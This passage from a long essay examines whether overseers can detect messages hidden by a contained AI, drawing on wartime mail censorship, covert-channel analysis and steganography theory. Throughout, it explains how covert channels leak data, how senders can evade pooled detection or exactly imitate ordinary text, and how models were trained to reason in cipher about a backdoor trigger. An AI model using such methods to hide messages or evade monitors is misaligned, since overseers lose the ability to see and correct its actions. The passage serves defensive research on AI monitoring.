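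Improving s hardly helps, because even a test that caught every guilty letter would flag about 20 innocent letters for each guilty one in the first example. For half the flagged letters to be guilty, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.05%. Adding a second, equally good test and flagging only the letters that fail both would raise the guilty share to about five in six, if the tests made their mistakes independently. But two readers' mistakes are rarely independent, because a letter that one finds strange will often seem strange to the other.

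### Opening letters with and without a clue

From 1953 to 1973 the CIA secretly and illegally opened mail between the United States and the Soviet Union as it passed through New York. In *The CIA's Mail Intercepts*, the Rockefeller Commission, which President Ford set up to investigate the agency, gave figures for the project's last full year. That year the CIA handled about 4.35 million items, examined the outside of 2.3 million, photographed about 33,000 envelopes and opened 8,700. It circulated more than 3,800 reports internally and sent about 1,400 items to the FBI.

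Those figures count the paper sent, and nobody seems to have counted how many letters turned out to be useful. The commission found the project's value hard to assess. CIA staff agreed that it taught them something about secret writing and foreign censorship, but James Schlesinger, the agency's director in 1973, doubted that the results were worth the risk.

The Church Committee's Senate investigation was harsher. Its *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) shows that 28.3 million letters were made available over the whole twenty years and 215,820 were opened. A senior FBI official told the committee that the project had not led to identifying a single foreign illegal agent, a spy living under a false identity. The CIA's former director of security called the product "worthless". By one CIA estimate, officers had picked three-quarters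 of the letters at random. One officer testified that he liked to choose items from Central and South America, which the post office had put in the wrong bag.

The FBI opened far fewer letters and did better. In March 1959 it interrogated an illegal agent, who described how he and others had been told to write to their superiors. Following some of these instructions left visible signs on the outside of an envelope. In a programme called Survey No. 1, FBI agents in New York then looked over more than 425,000 letters a week to Western Europe, or about 150 million by the time the programme ended in 1966. They opened 1,011 of them. Together, the programme and a smaller operation in Washington located three illegal agents.

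Survey No. 4, in Miami, began with an espionage case. The Bureau knew some of the false names and cover addresses that a Latin American intelligence service used for its mail. It screened 12,000 to 20,000 letters a day for three and a half years, opened 400 and found about 60 items with secret writing.

| Programme | Letters available | Letters opened or tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret Ink Bureau, 1918–19 | Unknown | About 62,000 | About 50 important letters |
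| CIA, New York, 1953–73 | 28.3 million | 215,820 | No illegal agent identified, according to an FBI official |
| FBI Survey No. 1, New York, 1959–66 | About 150 million | 1,011 | Three illegal agents, counting Washington |
| FBI Survey No. 4, Miami, 1963–66 | 11 to 26 million | 400 | Two agents and about 60 items with secret writing |

The Miami figures provide a second base rate, for mail that nobody had sorted by suspicion. Sixty guilty letters out of 11 to 26 million is between one in 180,000 and one in 430,000. At one in 250,000, the test that catches 99% of guilty letters and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones would flag about 2,500 letters for each guilty one. Using the FBI's list of names and addresses, agents opened about seven letters for each guilty one they found. They opened some 340 innocent letters out of perhaps 15 million, a false-positive rate of about 0.002%. The Bureau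 had no way to tell how many guilty letters the list missed.

The comparison with the CIA is somewhat unfair. The CIA wanted any intelligence it could get, and its laboratory had time to test only a small part of the mail it opened. It may also have been reading the wrong mail, since the agents the FBI was looking for wrote to cover addresses in Western Europe. However, the FBI learned this from sources other than the letters.

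Good clues also become less useful in practice. FBI headquarters told agents to select letters with several of the suspicious features, but the Church Committee found that they frequently opened letters with only one, which might be present in most American letters. When the Bureau applied the same features to incoming mail in New York, it opened about 2,350 letters and identified nobody.

### Messages missing from the record

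All these yields include only messages that somebody found. An undetected message usually becomes known only if the sender's side later opens its files or a participant talks. We know about Pryor's letters because he kept them and his son wanted to read them. Bond (2014), in *MI9's escape and evasion mapping programme 1939-1945*, notes that earlier studies had largely overlooked intelligence from the camps. The British censorship had a section for finding codes and double meanings in letters, including prisoners' letters. The government withheld the section's official history until 2004, according to its National Archives catalogue entry, *Code Section War History*.

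This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that remain visible. It makes censors look better than they were, because they kept records of the messages they caught, but most of the ones they missed were never recorded. It probably also makes hidden messages look clumsier than they were, since a sixth doll letter with the right address and duller contents would be unknown today.

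Friedman's extracts also do not record how many innocent letters the ink laboratory wrongly suspected, so the 1% in the calculation above is an assumption with no historical figure to replace it. ScienceBlogs' *Secret messages hidden in letters sent by prisoners of war* (2016) describes a British manual that used prisoners' letters to train censors, but could not determine whether those letters were genuine or invented for the lesson.

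An overseer can partly remedy this by planting outputs with known hidden messages and counting how many the monitor catches. The FBI ran a similar test in New York in 1961, when post office employees were sorting incoming mail for it. The Bureau mailed letters with the features the employees were supposed to notice, and they performed badly enough that FBI agents replaced them that September. Such a test measures only how well a monitor finds the kinds of message its testers thought of.

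### Senders nobody can arrest

Much of what worked against human senders relied on evidence from their lives outside the messages and on punishment. Dickinson stayed in hotels, quarrelled with a customer and spent traceable banknotes, and the court could give her ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. A contained AI leaves logs, but it has no life outside the channel for an investigator to search. Overseers can retrain it or shut it down, but it is unclear whether that prospect would deter it. Punishment has limits even with human senders, since the Aryan Brotherhood's leaders were already in solitary confinement when they sent their orders.

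Human senders also had to arrange their codes. MI9 taught its codes in lectures, and Dickinson said that a Japanese naval attaché had brought her code to the doll shop, along with $25,000. Such meetings gave investigators another chance to discover the code, but they would lose that chance if Schroeder de Witt is right that capable agents can settle on a code without meeting. The FBI got its best clues from a captured agent who explained the system, but an AI questioned by its overseers may not know what its own outputs contain, or may not report it truthfully.

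Unlike censors, overseers can restore an AI to an earlier state, ask it the same question a thousand times with small changes, and compare the answers. A German censor who had doubts about one of Pryor's letters had only that letter, and could not find out how Pryor would have written it with nothing to hide.

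## How does computer security find and measure channels nobody intended?

Computer security specialists can study a system's design and work out which hidden channels it allows before anyone uses them, whereas censors could look for hidden messages only in the mail that reached them.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs a program owned by someone else on private data. The customer wants the results but doesn't want the program to leak the data to that owner. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. Wrong results at least give the customer evidence for a complaint, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

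Even a program that can't send messages or write to its owner's files may have to produce a bill, and the owner must get a copy. The program could hide the customer's data in the amount. Suppose the customer would pay anything from $100.00 to $110.23 without complaint. The program can choose among 1,024 amounts, which gives it 10 bits, enough to encode an income of up to a million dollars to the nearest thousand. Lampson thought that restricting the form of the bill could reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it would take much more.

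His remedy was to let the customer decide the bill, much as companies do when they send a purchase order. The customer works out the price from the owner's published rates, and the owner can turn the job down. Since the program has no influence on the amount, it can't use the amount to send a message. This doesn't work for a contained AI's answers, because overseers who could work out the answers themselves would not need the AI.

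Lampson also considered forbidding the program to call any other program, but he found this quite impractical, because even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can leak data. He pointed out that a confined program must also keep no data from one run to the next. Otherwise it could store a customer's data and hand it over when the program's owner next ran it. An AI agent that keeps notes between sessions breaks this rule.

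### Full disks and slow pages

Lampson used the term "covert channel" only for things not meant to carry any information, such as a program's effect on the computer's speed. He called the bill a "legitimate" channel because its purpose is to tell the owner something. The US Department of Defense later used the term more broadly. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of its 1985 criteria for trusted computer systems, defines a covert channel as any channel that a running program can exploit to transfer information in violation of the system's security policy.

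The Department distinguished storage channels from timing channels. In a storage channel, one program changes something that the system stores, and another program detects the change. In a timing channel, one program changes how long something takes, and another program detects the difference.

In *Covert Channel Analysis*, Loepere (1984) explained both to the developers of Multics, an operating system that let many people share one computer. His storage example was a shared disk. A program that handles secret files either fills the last free space on the disk or leaves it empty. A program without clearance then requests space and learns one bit from whether the request fails, without ever opening a secret file.

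His timing example used paging. A computer with too little memory keeps some of its data on disk in blocks called pages, and a program that needs a missing page has to wait while the system fetches it. If one program requests many missing pages, other programs wait longer for theirs, and one of them can measure the delay. This channel is noisy because every program on the machine needs pages, but Loepere thought it could carry information at a low rate when few people were using the system.

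Neither example is likely to happen by accident, since one program has to signal while another watches. Loepere worried about the Trojan horse, a useful program in which its author has hidden code that steals data from whoever runs it. With a contained AI, nobody needs to plant such code, because the AI itself could send the signals.

### Listing what two programs share

The Multics developers searched for unintended channels by brainstorming. Several people who knew the system well shut themselves in a room and proposed ways to misuse its mechanisms, while the others told each speaker "how stupid the ideas are". They then checked whether each suggested channel existed, how easy it was to use and how fast it could carry data.

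Brainstorming finds only what somebody in the room happens to think of, and another group can't easily check the result. Richard Kemmerer proposed a more systematic search in 1983, the shared resource matrix, which the National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) sets out step by step. The analyst lists every operation that a program can request and every resource those operations touch. In each cell of the table, the analyst writes R if the operation reads the resource, meaning that its result reveals something about it, and M if the operation modifies it. Here is a small invented example:

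| Operation | File contents | Free disk space | File lock | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a file for exclusive use | – | – | R, M | – |
| Read a file | R | – | – | – |
| Add to a file | M | R, M | – | – |
| Close a file | – | – | M | – |
| Ask the time | – | – | – | R |

A column can contain a channel only if it has both an R and an M. That rules out the clock, which programs can read but not change. File contents have both letters, but the system checks a program's clearance before letting it read a file, so the analyst marks that column as a legal channel. Free disk space is a potential covert channel, for the reason Loepere gave, and so is the file lock. If a program with secret clearance opens an unclassified file for exclusive use, an uncleared program that tries to open it will get an error.

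The analyst must also look for indirect reading. Suppose the system pauses the printers whenever the disk is nearly full. Anyone who can see the print queue can learn something about the disk, so the operation "look at the print queue" needs an R in the disk column. The analyst adds such entries until none are left. Some of the remaining candidate channels will carry nothing useful or connect a program only with itself. For the rest, the analyst has to find a realistic way of using the channel, because some channels work only in theory.

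This is laborious. The National Computer Security Center reported that a related method, tracing information through a system's source code by hand, took two programmer-years for Secure Xenix, a version of the Unix operating system. Automated tools are faster but raise many false alarms. One tool flagged 68 possible leaks in SCOMP, another secure system, of which 14 were covert channels. A different tool flagged 117 in a program of only 20 lines, and all but one were false. These false alarms matter less than a mail censor's, because analysts clear them once for each version of the system rather than every day.

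Missed channels are a more serious problem. Analysts used the Xenix reference manuals to build a matrix for three variables, then compared it with the source code. Because they had relied on the manuals, they had missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another.

A matrix of this kind can cover the computer around a contained AI, including its files, locks and queues. It helps little with the AI's answers. The AI may write them and the overseer may read them, so an analyst would mark them as a legal channel and examine them no further, even if their wording hid a message.

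### How fast can a channel leak?

The next step is to estimate the channel's capacity. *Covert Channel Capacity* (Millen, 1987) models the computer as a Shannon communication channel. The input is what the sender does, the output is what the receiver sees, and everyone else's activity determines the noise.

Millen's example amounts to a single switch that several people can flip. The sender either flips it or leaves it alone between the receiver's looks. If nobody else touches it, the receiver learns one bit per look. If the others are equally likely to flip it an odd or an even number of times, the receiver learns nothing. Between these extremes, the capacity is 1 − H(q) bits per look, where q is the probability that the others flip it an even number of times. The same formula applies when an overseer flips some of an AI's answers at random.

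The same switch can therefore have any capacity from zero to one bit, depending on what other users are doing. The National Computer Security Center advised analysts to assume no noise and no delays from other programs to the sender and receiver, which gives the maximum rate.

For a timing channel, the calculation has to allow for signals of different lengths. Suppose that the sender can cause either a short delay of one time unit or a long delay of two. Let N(t) be the number of different messages that take exactly t units. Each message begins with a short signal, which leaves t − 1 units for the rest, or with a long one, which leaves t − 2. So

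N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2).

There is one message of one unit, and there are two of two units, three of three units and five of four units. By ten units there are 89, and picking one of 89 messages conveys 6.5 bits, or 0.65 bits per unit. For long messages, N(t) grows in proportion to xᵗ for some number x. Substituting xᵗ into the equation and dividing by it gives

1/x + 1/x² = 1.

The positive solution is x = 1.618, so the capacity is log₂ 1.618, or about 0.69 bits per unit. If a unit is a tenth of a second, the channel can leak about 7 bits a second.

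If the sender used both signals equally often, the average signal would last 1.5 units and the capacity would be slightly lower, at 0.67 bits per unit. The sender can do better by using the short signal 62% of the time. Being able to choose this mix matters more when an overseer tries to slow the channel down. Stretching the long signal from two units to ten changes the equation to 1/x + 1/x¹⁰ = 1, and the capacity falls to 0.26 bits per unit. The long signal takes five times as long, but the capacity falls by a factor of only 2.7 because the sender now uses that signal less often.

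*The Rainbow Books*, the series of security manuals that includes the National Computer Security Center's guide, applies a later, more general version of Millen's method to two channels in Secure Xenix. In the first, the sender either filled a table of files in use or left a slot free. The Center put the capacity of this channel at 47.63 bits a second. In the second, the receiver tried to delete a directory to find out whether it was empty. This was slow, and the capacity was only 0.512 bits a second.

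A simpler formula gave 47.28 and 0.572 for the same two channels. The two figures for the second channel can't both be right. The simpler formula assumes an equal mix of zeros and ones, which a sender could use, so the true maximum should be at least 0.572. The error is small, but it is a reason to treat such estimates as rough, especially when a channel is close to a limit.

### Removing, slowing or auditing a channel

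The best response is to remove the channel. If each user of the shared disk has a fixed allowance, and the allowances add up to no more than the disk holds, nobody can tell whether anyone else has used up theirs. This wastes space, because one user can't use another's spare allowance. Some resources, such as the wiring that connects processors to memory, can't be divided among users in this way. Programs at different clearance levels can take turns using them, but that may leave processors idle.

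If removing a channel is impractical, the developers can slow it or make it noisier. A delay hardly affects honest users if it is tied to an event they seldom trigger. For example, programs rarely run out of disk space unless someone is using the disk to signal, so the developers can add a pause before each "disk full" error with little effect on ordinary users.

Adding noise can also require little overhead. Many systems number programs in the order they start. A sender can use this to leak 10 to 500 bits a second, because a receiver can start two programs and tell from their numbers whether the sender started one in between. Assigning the numbers at random reduces this channel to almost nothing, with negligible overhead. Another technique, "fuzzy time", makes the clocks that programs can see slightly unreliable, and it slowed one VAX computer by 5 to 6%.

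Auditing leaves the channel open but records its use, in the hope of deterring people. It works best when the recorded event is rare. Loepere thought that a run of failed requests for space on a full disk would look suspicious in a log. A log of page requests would be useless, because programs make them constantly. An overseer who audits AI agents should therefore look first at errors that honest agents seldom cause. The National Computer Security Center said that a log usually can't show whether the signals were information or noise, let alone what a sender leaked, which the sender can encrypt.

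Loepere matched the response to the channel's speed:

| Estimated rate | Permitted responses |
|---|---|
| Over 100 bits a second | Remove, or slow to a lower class |
| 10 to 100 | Remove, slow or audit |
| 1 to 10 | Remove, slow, audit or document for the administrator |
| Under 1 | Ignore |

### Why one bit a second?

The Department of Defense used similar limits in its 1985 criteria. It called a channel of more than 100 bits a second "high" because many terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if secrets could leave as fast as a terminal could print them. It considered channels of less than one bit a second acceptable in most settings. It also wanted systems, where possible, to be able to audit any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds. These rates are capacities, though the Department called them bandwidths.

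Leaks of one bit a second were accepted because slow channels were "deeply ingrained" in the design of shared computers, and removing them would have slowed the system for everyone. The limit reflects what was practical for developers in 1985, so a leak of one bit a second could still be harmful.

The National Computer Security Center said much the same in 1993. It kept the limits of 1 and 0.1 bits a second but wrote that no specific policy justified them. It gave two examples to show that the right limit depends on the secret. In one, a system that processes 10,000 satellite images of farmland has a channel of 10,000 bits a second. Each image contains about 2 million bits, so an hour's leak would release about 18 images, or less than 0.2% of the total. The Center thought this threat negligible.

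Its other example was a system that generates 64-bit encryption keys, each of which stays in use for eight hours. At only 0.1 bits a second, a key would leak in less than 11 minutes, and an enemy could use it for most of its eight hours. The Center suggested a limit of about 0.002 bits a second, so that the key would expire before all of it leaked. That limit is five million times lower than the tolerable rate in the first example.

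The limits also apply to each channel separately. The criteria did not require developers to add up channels that a sender could use at the same time, although the Center recommended considering them. This omission would be serious for AI agents, because 30,000 agents that each had one channel of 0.09 bits a second, just too slow to require auditing, could together leak 2,700 bits a second.

### Acknowledgements and the Pump

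Some channels remain because the system needs the signal that leaks. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) gives the example of a payroll system. An unclassified program records each employee's hours, and a classified program uses them to calculate pay. The unclassified program resets the hours every week, but only after the classified program confirms that it has finished. The classified program can send secrets to the unclassified one by varying how long it takes to confirm.

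Blocking the confirmation closes the channel, but then the unclassified program can't tell whether its message arrived. If the message gets lost, the record of hours may be gone before anyone has calculated the pay. Moskowitz and Kang concluded that nobody can entirely eliminate covert channels from many practical systems of this kind. DST Group, an Australian defence research organisation, agreed that eliminating them would have significant operational drawbacks.

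Moskowitz and Kang measured the cost of adding noise in another case, a database with copies at several levels of secrecy. An unclassified user can update the database only if every higher-level user's copy accepts the change. One of those users can send a 1 by rejecting an update, or try to send a 0 by accepting it. To disrupt this, the system can make each user's copy reject updates at random with probability p. With 13 other users voting, their formulas give these results:

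| Chance that each copy rejects at random | Capacity, bits per attempt | Average attempts per successful honest update |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.33 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 4.9 |
| 20% | 0.03 | 28 |

Reducing the leak by 97% makes the database 28 times slower for honest users.

The same researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory sought a better trade-off with the Pump, which they introduced in Kang and Moskowitz (1993), *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*. The Pump is a buffer between a low-security sender and a high-security receiver. It stores each message from the low side and acknowledges it, then delivers it to the high side and deletes its copy once the high side confirms receipt. The low side therefore gets an assurance that its message is safe, but never receives the high side's confirmation.

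The remaining difficulty is when the Pump should send its own acknowledgement. If it always answered immediately, a fast sender could fill the buffer, which would reveal that the high side was slow. So the Pump waits for a random time that depends on a moving average of the high side's recent response times. If the average covers the last 30 messages, for example, delaying one confirmation by three seconds changes the average by only a tenth of a second, which is hard to detect among random delays. To send a clear signal, the high side would have to change its pace for many messages in a row.

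Moskowitz and Kang, who invented the Pump, wrote that it does not reduce performance when the two sides respond at about the same speed. When the high side is slower, the low side has to wait for it, although a sender that needs reliable delivery can't run ahead of its receiver for long anyway. Some leakage remains because the acknowledgements still follow the high side's average speed, and the inventors called the design "quasi-secure" partly because of this. Xing, Kang and Chen wrote much later in *NetWarden* that existing defences against network covert channels all reduced performance, and they designed their own system to limit the loss. Overseers who control the timing of an AI's outputs face the same trade-off between leakage and performance.

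### When the secret is short

Moskowitz and Kang mainly objected to relying on capacity alone. Capacity is an average over unlimited time, so it is a poor measure of the risk to a secret only a few bits long. Under the 1985 criteria, a channel slower than one bit a second was usually acceptable, but at one bit a second a 256-bit encryption key leaks in 4 minutes and 16 seconds.

They showed that even a channel with zero capacity can be dangerous. Imagine a channel whose first bit takes one tick of the clock, its second takes two ticks, its third four, and so on, doubling each time. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate is

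n / (2ⁿ − 1),

which approaches zero as n grows. By the usual definition the channel has no capacity, yet it carries a 4-bit message perfectly in 15 ticks. If a tick is one second, it carries a 16-bit message in about 18 hours, although a 256-bit key would take far longer than the age of the universe. They also described a channel that sends 100 bits in its first tick and nothing but noise afterwards. Its capacity is zero too.

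They proposed supplementing capacity with a small message criterion, which states how much short-term leakage a system's owners will tolerate. It covers the length of the message in bits, the time it takes, and its fidelity, meaning how accurately it arrives. An overseer might decide, for example, that no 10-bit message should get out within a week with more than 60% accuracy. The owners could tighten the criterion as their secrets became more sensitive.

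Fidelity belongs in the criterion because a secret received with errors may be worthless or almost as useful as an exact copy. Suppose a receiver gets a 256-bit key with 99% of the bits correct and can test guesses. About three-quarters of the time, no more than three bits will be wrong, and a computer can easily find the key in fewer than three million guesses. If only 90% of the bits are correct, about 26 will be wrong, and there are roughly 10³⁵ ways to choose which ones. But if the secret is a single yes or no, a receiver who gets it with 90% accuracy learns most of it.

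The National Computer Security Center's guide, published in November 1993, had addressed part of this problem seven months before Moskowitz and Kang presented their paper. Its example of the 64-bit key makes the same point about short secrets, and it warned that a channel that works only briefly still matters if it can leak a lot of data in that time. It recommended that developers make delays adjustable where practical, so that each site could set its own limits after studying the threats it faced. But it expressed those limits as rates, without separate limits on the length and accuracy of a message.

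Moskowitz and Kang left the numbers in their criterion for the system's owners to choose and promised practical guidance in future work. To choose them, the owners have to know which short messages would do harm. This is simple for an encryption key, because its length and lifetime are known. It is much harder for a contained AI that knows thousands of facts about its overseers and their work, and harder still if the AI can pick the most damaging fact, as in the strategic confinement argument.

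## How much can a message hide before a watcher can tell?

A contained AI that wants to avoid notice cannot use a channel's whole capacity. The theory of steganography covers how much it can hide while keeping the risk of detection low.

Much of the theory starts from the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them write to each other only if he can read every letter. He hopes to fool one of them with a forged or altered letter, so they insist on being able to authenticate their letters.

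Simmons found that the authentication itself leaves room for a hidden message. His *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* later summarised the result: prisoners with r bits of authentication can use some for a hidden channel and keep the rest as protection against forgery. With 20 bits, a forger has about one chance in a million of succeeding. If the prisoners use 10 of those bits to plan their escape, the forger's chance rises to about one in a thousand, but the visible letter does not change.

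Later versions usually assume a passive warden, who reads each message and passes or stops it without altering it. The warden wins by detecting that a message is hidden, even without decoding it.

### Comparing ordinary and altered messages

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's task as a choice between two explanations of a message: an ordinary sender wrote it, or a sender with something to hide did. Let P(x) be the probability that the ordinary sender writes message x, and Q(x) the probability that the hiding sender does. The relative entropy between them is

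D = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)].

D is zero if the two senders write every message equally often, and it grows as their habits diverge.

The value of D limits every possible detector, including those that nobody has invented yet. If α is the detector's false-positive rate and β is the chance that it misses a hiding sender, then

α log₂ [α / (1 − β)] + (1 − α) log₂ [(1 − α) / β] ≤ D.

If a detector never flags an innocent sender, the probability that it misses a sender who is hiding a message is at least 2^−D. When D is 0.1 bits, it misses at least 93% of the time.

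Suppose an AI normally chooses "but" and "however" equally often, and that hiding messages makes it choose "however" 60% of the time. D is then 0.029 bits per choice. D adds up over independent choices, so it reaches 2.9 bits after 100 choices and 29 bits after 1,000. At a false-positive rate of 1%, every detector must miss at least 12% of hiding senders after 100 choices. Counting the "howevers" misses about 70% of them after 100 choices, but only about one in 30,000 after 1,000. In general, the best detector's chance of a miss falls exponentially as the number of independent messages grows.

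All of this depends on knowing P, the ordinary distribution. Cachin warned that a mathematically sound model can still fail to match reality. For example, a perfectly encrypted message looks exactly like random bits, so it is undetectable wherever people ordinarily send each other random bits, but no warden would let prisoners do that.

### The square root law

A sender who doesn't know the ordinary distribution exactly will leave some statistical trace. Suppose that a text contains n choices between "but" and "however", and that the sender alters m of them, each of which then comes out as "however" 60% of the time instead of 50%. On average, this adds 0.1m "howevers". In innocent text, the count varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5√n. The trace, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

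0.1m / 0.5√n = m / 5√n.

Under the square root law, a sender who wants to keep the risk of detection constant can increase the hidden payload only in proportion to the square root of the amount of text. A hundred times more text allows only ten times more payload, so the sender has to hide less per page as the pages accumulate. A sender who keeps hiding at a fixed rate will eventually give a good detector enough evidence to detect the hidden messages.

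Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, proves a square root law for images made of independent pixels. If the payload grows faster than the square root of the image's size, a detector can become as accurate as the warden likes, but if it grows more slowly, every detector eventually does little better than guess. Ker and others extended the law to images in which each pixel depends on the one before it. Real photographs are more complicated, but the law seems to hold for them too. Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, tested three real methods of hiding data against four detectors and found close agreement with the law.

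### Why overseers should pool outputs

The law favours a watcher who examines many outputs together. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker imagines police who seize a computer full of pictures. Any realistic detector will flag some of the pictures even if the owner is innocent, which is the base-rate problem that mail censors faced. Ker proposes combining the scores of all the pictures to judge whether the whole collection looks suspicious.

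Suppose a detector gives each AI answer a suspicion score, and a hidden message raises that score by a fifth of a standard deviation. One score is almost worthless as evidence. But the average of 400 scores has a standard deviation 20 times smaller, so the same rise amounts to four standard deviations. Without hidden messages, a rise that large would occur by chance in about one batch in 30,000. Ker ran tens of millions of detection tests on images and found that pooling the results could reliably reveal even hidden messages that used a tiny proportion of the available space.

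The sender's best strategy depends on how the warden combines the scores from different pictures. If the warden only counts the pictures with positive scores, the sender does best to fill a few pictures completely and leave the rest unaltered. If the warden averages the scores, the sender gains nothing by concentrating the hidden message in a few pictures. However, some image detectors give a few innocent pictures extreme scores, and a warden who averages then needs more pictures to gather the same evidence.

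Pooling also reveals less if most outputs hide nothing. If only one AI agent in twenty hides anything, the average rise is a twentieth as large, and the overseer needs 400 times as many outputs to be equally sure. The overseer therefore benefits from pooling each agent's outputs separately as well as pooling them all together.

A sender who has a copy of the detector can do better than the square root law. In *Secure Payload Scaling For Source Adaptive Payload Allocation*, Dworetzky, Kaziakhmedov and Fridrich (2024) let the sender use a detector to decide how much to hide in each image. Changes to some images barely affect the detector's output, so the sender can put most of the payload in those. The safe payload then grew with the number of images to the power 0.85 instead of 0.5, for at least tens of thousands of images, so 100 times as many images allow about 50 times the payload.

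Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025), in *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, then gave the sender and the warden different detectors. This generally reduced the exponent, even when the warden's detector was the worse of the two. The exponent fell as low as 0.5 for a cautious sender who relied on a weak detector, and to 0.13 for a reckless one. At 0.13, sending a hundred times as many images lets the sender hide less than twice the payload. Dworetzky and Fridrich advise wardens to keep their detector secret and different from the sender's. If an overseer uses a copy of the contained AI as its monitor, the detector is neither secret nor different.

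### A sender who can imitate ordinary messages exactly

The square root law applies only if the sender leaves a statistical trace. If the sender can exactly match the distribution of ordinary messages, D is zero however many messages there are, so the warden gains nothing by pooling them. Wang and Moulin (2007), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, note that no statistical test can then reliably detect the hidden message. The payload can also grow in proportion to the length of the text.

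The table compares the two cases. We assume that a 500-word answer has 50 free word choices, each carrying at most one bit, and that the imperfect sender can leave a trace of two standard deviations.

| 500-word answers | Free choices | Most an imperfect sender can hide, in bits | Most an exact sender can hide, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 20,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

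Specialists long regarded the exact case as mostly theoretical. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* calls linear growth well established, but says that nobody is likely ever to build a perfectly secure system for covers as complex as digital media, because neither side knows their distribution perfectly. *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (2010) says that a similar law holds when the detector's knowledge is also imperfect. Not everyone accepted the square root law as the normal case. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) says the law should be taken "with a pinch of salt", since other models of hiding allow linear growth and the dispute is largely about which assumptions are realistic.

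Language models make the exact case more realistic. Nobody can write down the probability of a particular holiday photograph, but a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. For text that people expect an AI to write, a sender with access to these probabilities therefore knows the distribution of ordinary text and does not have to guess it.

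Exact hiding still requires the sender and receiver to share a secret key, because otherwise the warden could read the message as easily as the receiver. The receiver usually also needs the same model and the same preceding text to calculate the same probabilities. The sender has to control the random choice of each token, which a model that only writes text does not normally control. The sampling also has to be exact in the software as well as in theory. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, cite recent work that found statistical traces in software for theoretically secure methods.

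To guard against hidden messages, overseers can keep the sampling software out of the AI's reach and limit what its possible receivers share with it. Giving an AI tools weakens the first protection, and studies from 2026 found that agents with tools could communicate covertly while being monitored.

### Measuring what a reader can do with the text

If a sender can match the distribution of ordinary text, the overseer needs evidence from outside the text to detect a hidden message. Even if the sender can't do this, the overseer may not know what ordinary text looks like. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that this is a problem for the reasoning that models write before they answer, because someone collecting examples of innocent reasoning would first have to know which reasoning hides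 nothing.

Their alternative is to measure how much the text helps different readers. A receiver who knows the code should gain more from a message than an equally capable reader who doesn't, whom they call the sentinel. Let G(receiver) be the improvement in the receiver's score on some task after seeing the message, and G(sentinel) the sentinel's improvement. The steganographic gap is

G(receiver) − G(sentinel).

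Dividing by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap,

1 − G(sentinel) / G(receiver).

This is 0 if the message helps both equally and 1 if it helps only the receiver.

Anwar and colleagues considered the hiding abilities of current models only "nascent", so they tested the measure on models with hiding built in. In one experiment, they trained models to track a series of coin flips in notes that used code words for heads and tails. Each model acted as its own receiver. One that used four code words answered 52 percentage points more accurately with its notes than without them. A sentinel with no training in the code gained only about 4 points from the same notes, for a normalised gap of 0.92. A sentinel that knew two of the four words gained 37 points, for a gap of 0.29. When the sentinel was an identical copy of the receiver, the gap was about zero, as expected.

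The number of unknown code words did not reliably predict the size of the gap. Two models were each missing two words, but the gap was 0.29 for the model that knew two of the four words and 0.70 for an untrained model that read notes in a simpler two-word code. Giving a sentinel more time to reason narrowed the gap, because it more often worked out what the words meant.

In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a program containing a backdoor with a secret trigger. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further on chosen examples) to reason about the trigger in cipher, then tested who could recover the trigger. The gap grew as the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000. It was smaller for sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on the newer GPT-5. The researchers suggest that models from the same family may share patterns that help them read each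 other's cipher, or that GPT-5's stricter safeguards may have made it worse at recovering the trigger.

The gap also depends on the task the overseer chooses. When Anwar and colleagues applied a cipher that scrambled letters but left numerals unchanged, sentinels could still use the reasoning to solve maths problems, so the gap was near zero. The gap was large when the task was to tell whether the same text contained remarks about being in a test. An overseer who tests for the wrong secret could therefore conclude that nothing is hidden. This is a serious limitation if, as Schroeder de Witt argues, a capable AI can choose the most damaging fact to leak.

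The steganographic gap detects private codes, so it can also miss unwanted information that is visible to everyone. In a task about loans, a model learned to write gloomy summaries for English applicants and cheerful ones for Welsh applicants. Any capable reader could pick up the tone, so the gap was not positive, even though the summaries carried information the model was not supposed to mention.

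To use the measure, an overseer must be able to show the same message to the receiver and the sentinel in a safe setting and observe what each does. Any effect must also appear soon enough to measure. The measure suits an AI that leaves notes for itself, but it is much less useful when the receiver is an outside accomplice whom nobody can test.

### What models can hide when someone asks them to

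In October 2026, Tailor and colleagues measured more directly how well models can hide messages. They asked three small commercial models to do an ordinary task, such as offering travel advice, and to hide a secret phrase of up to 20 characters in the answer using one of six encoding rules they were given. Another copy of the same model then tried to recover the phrase from the answer and the rule.

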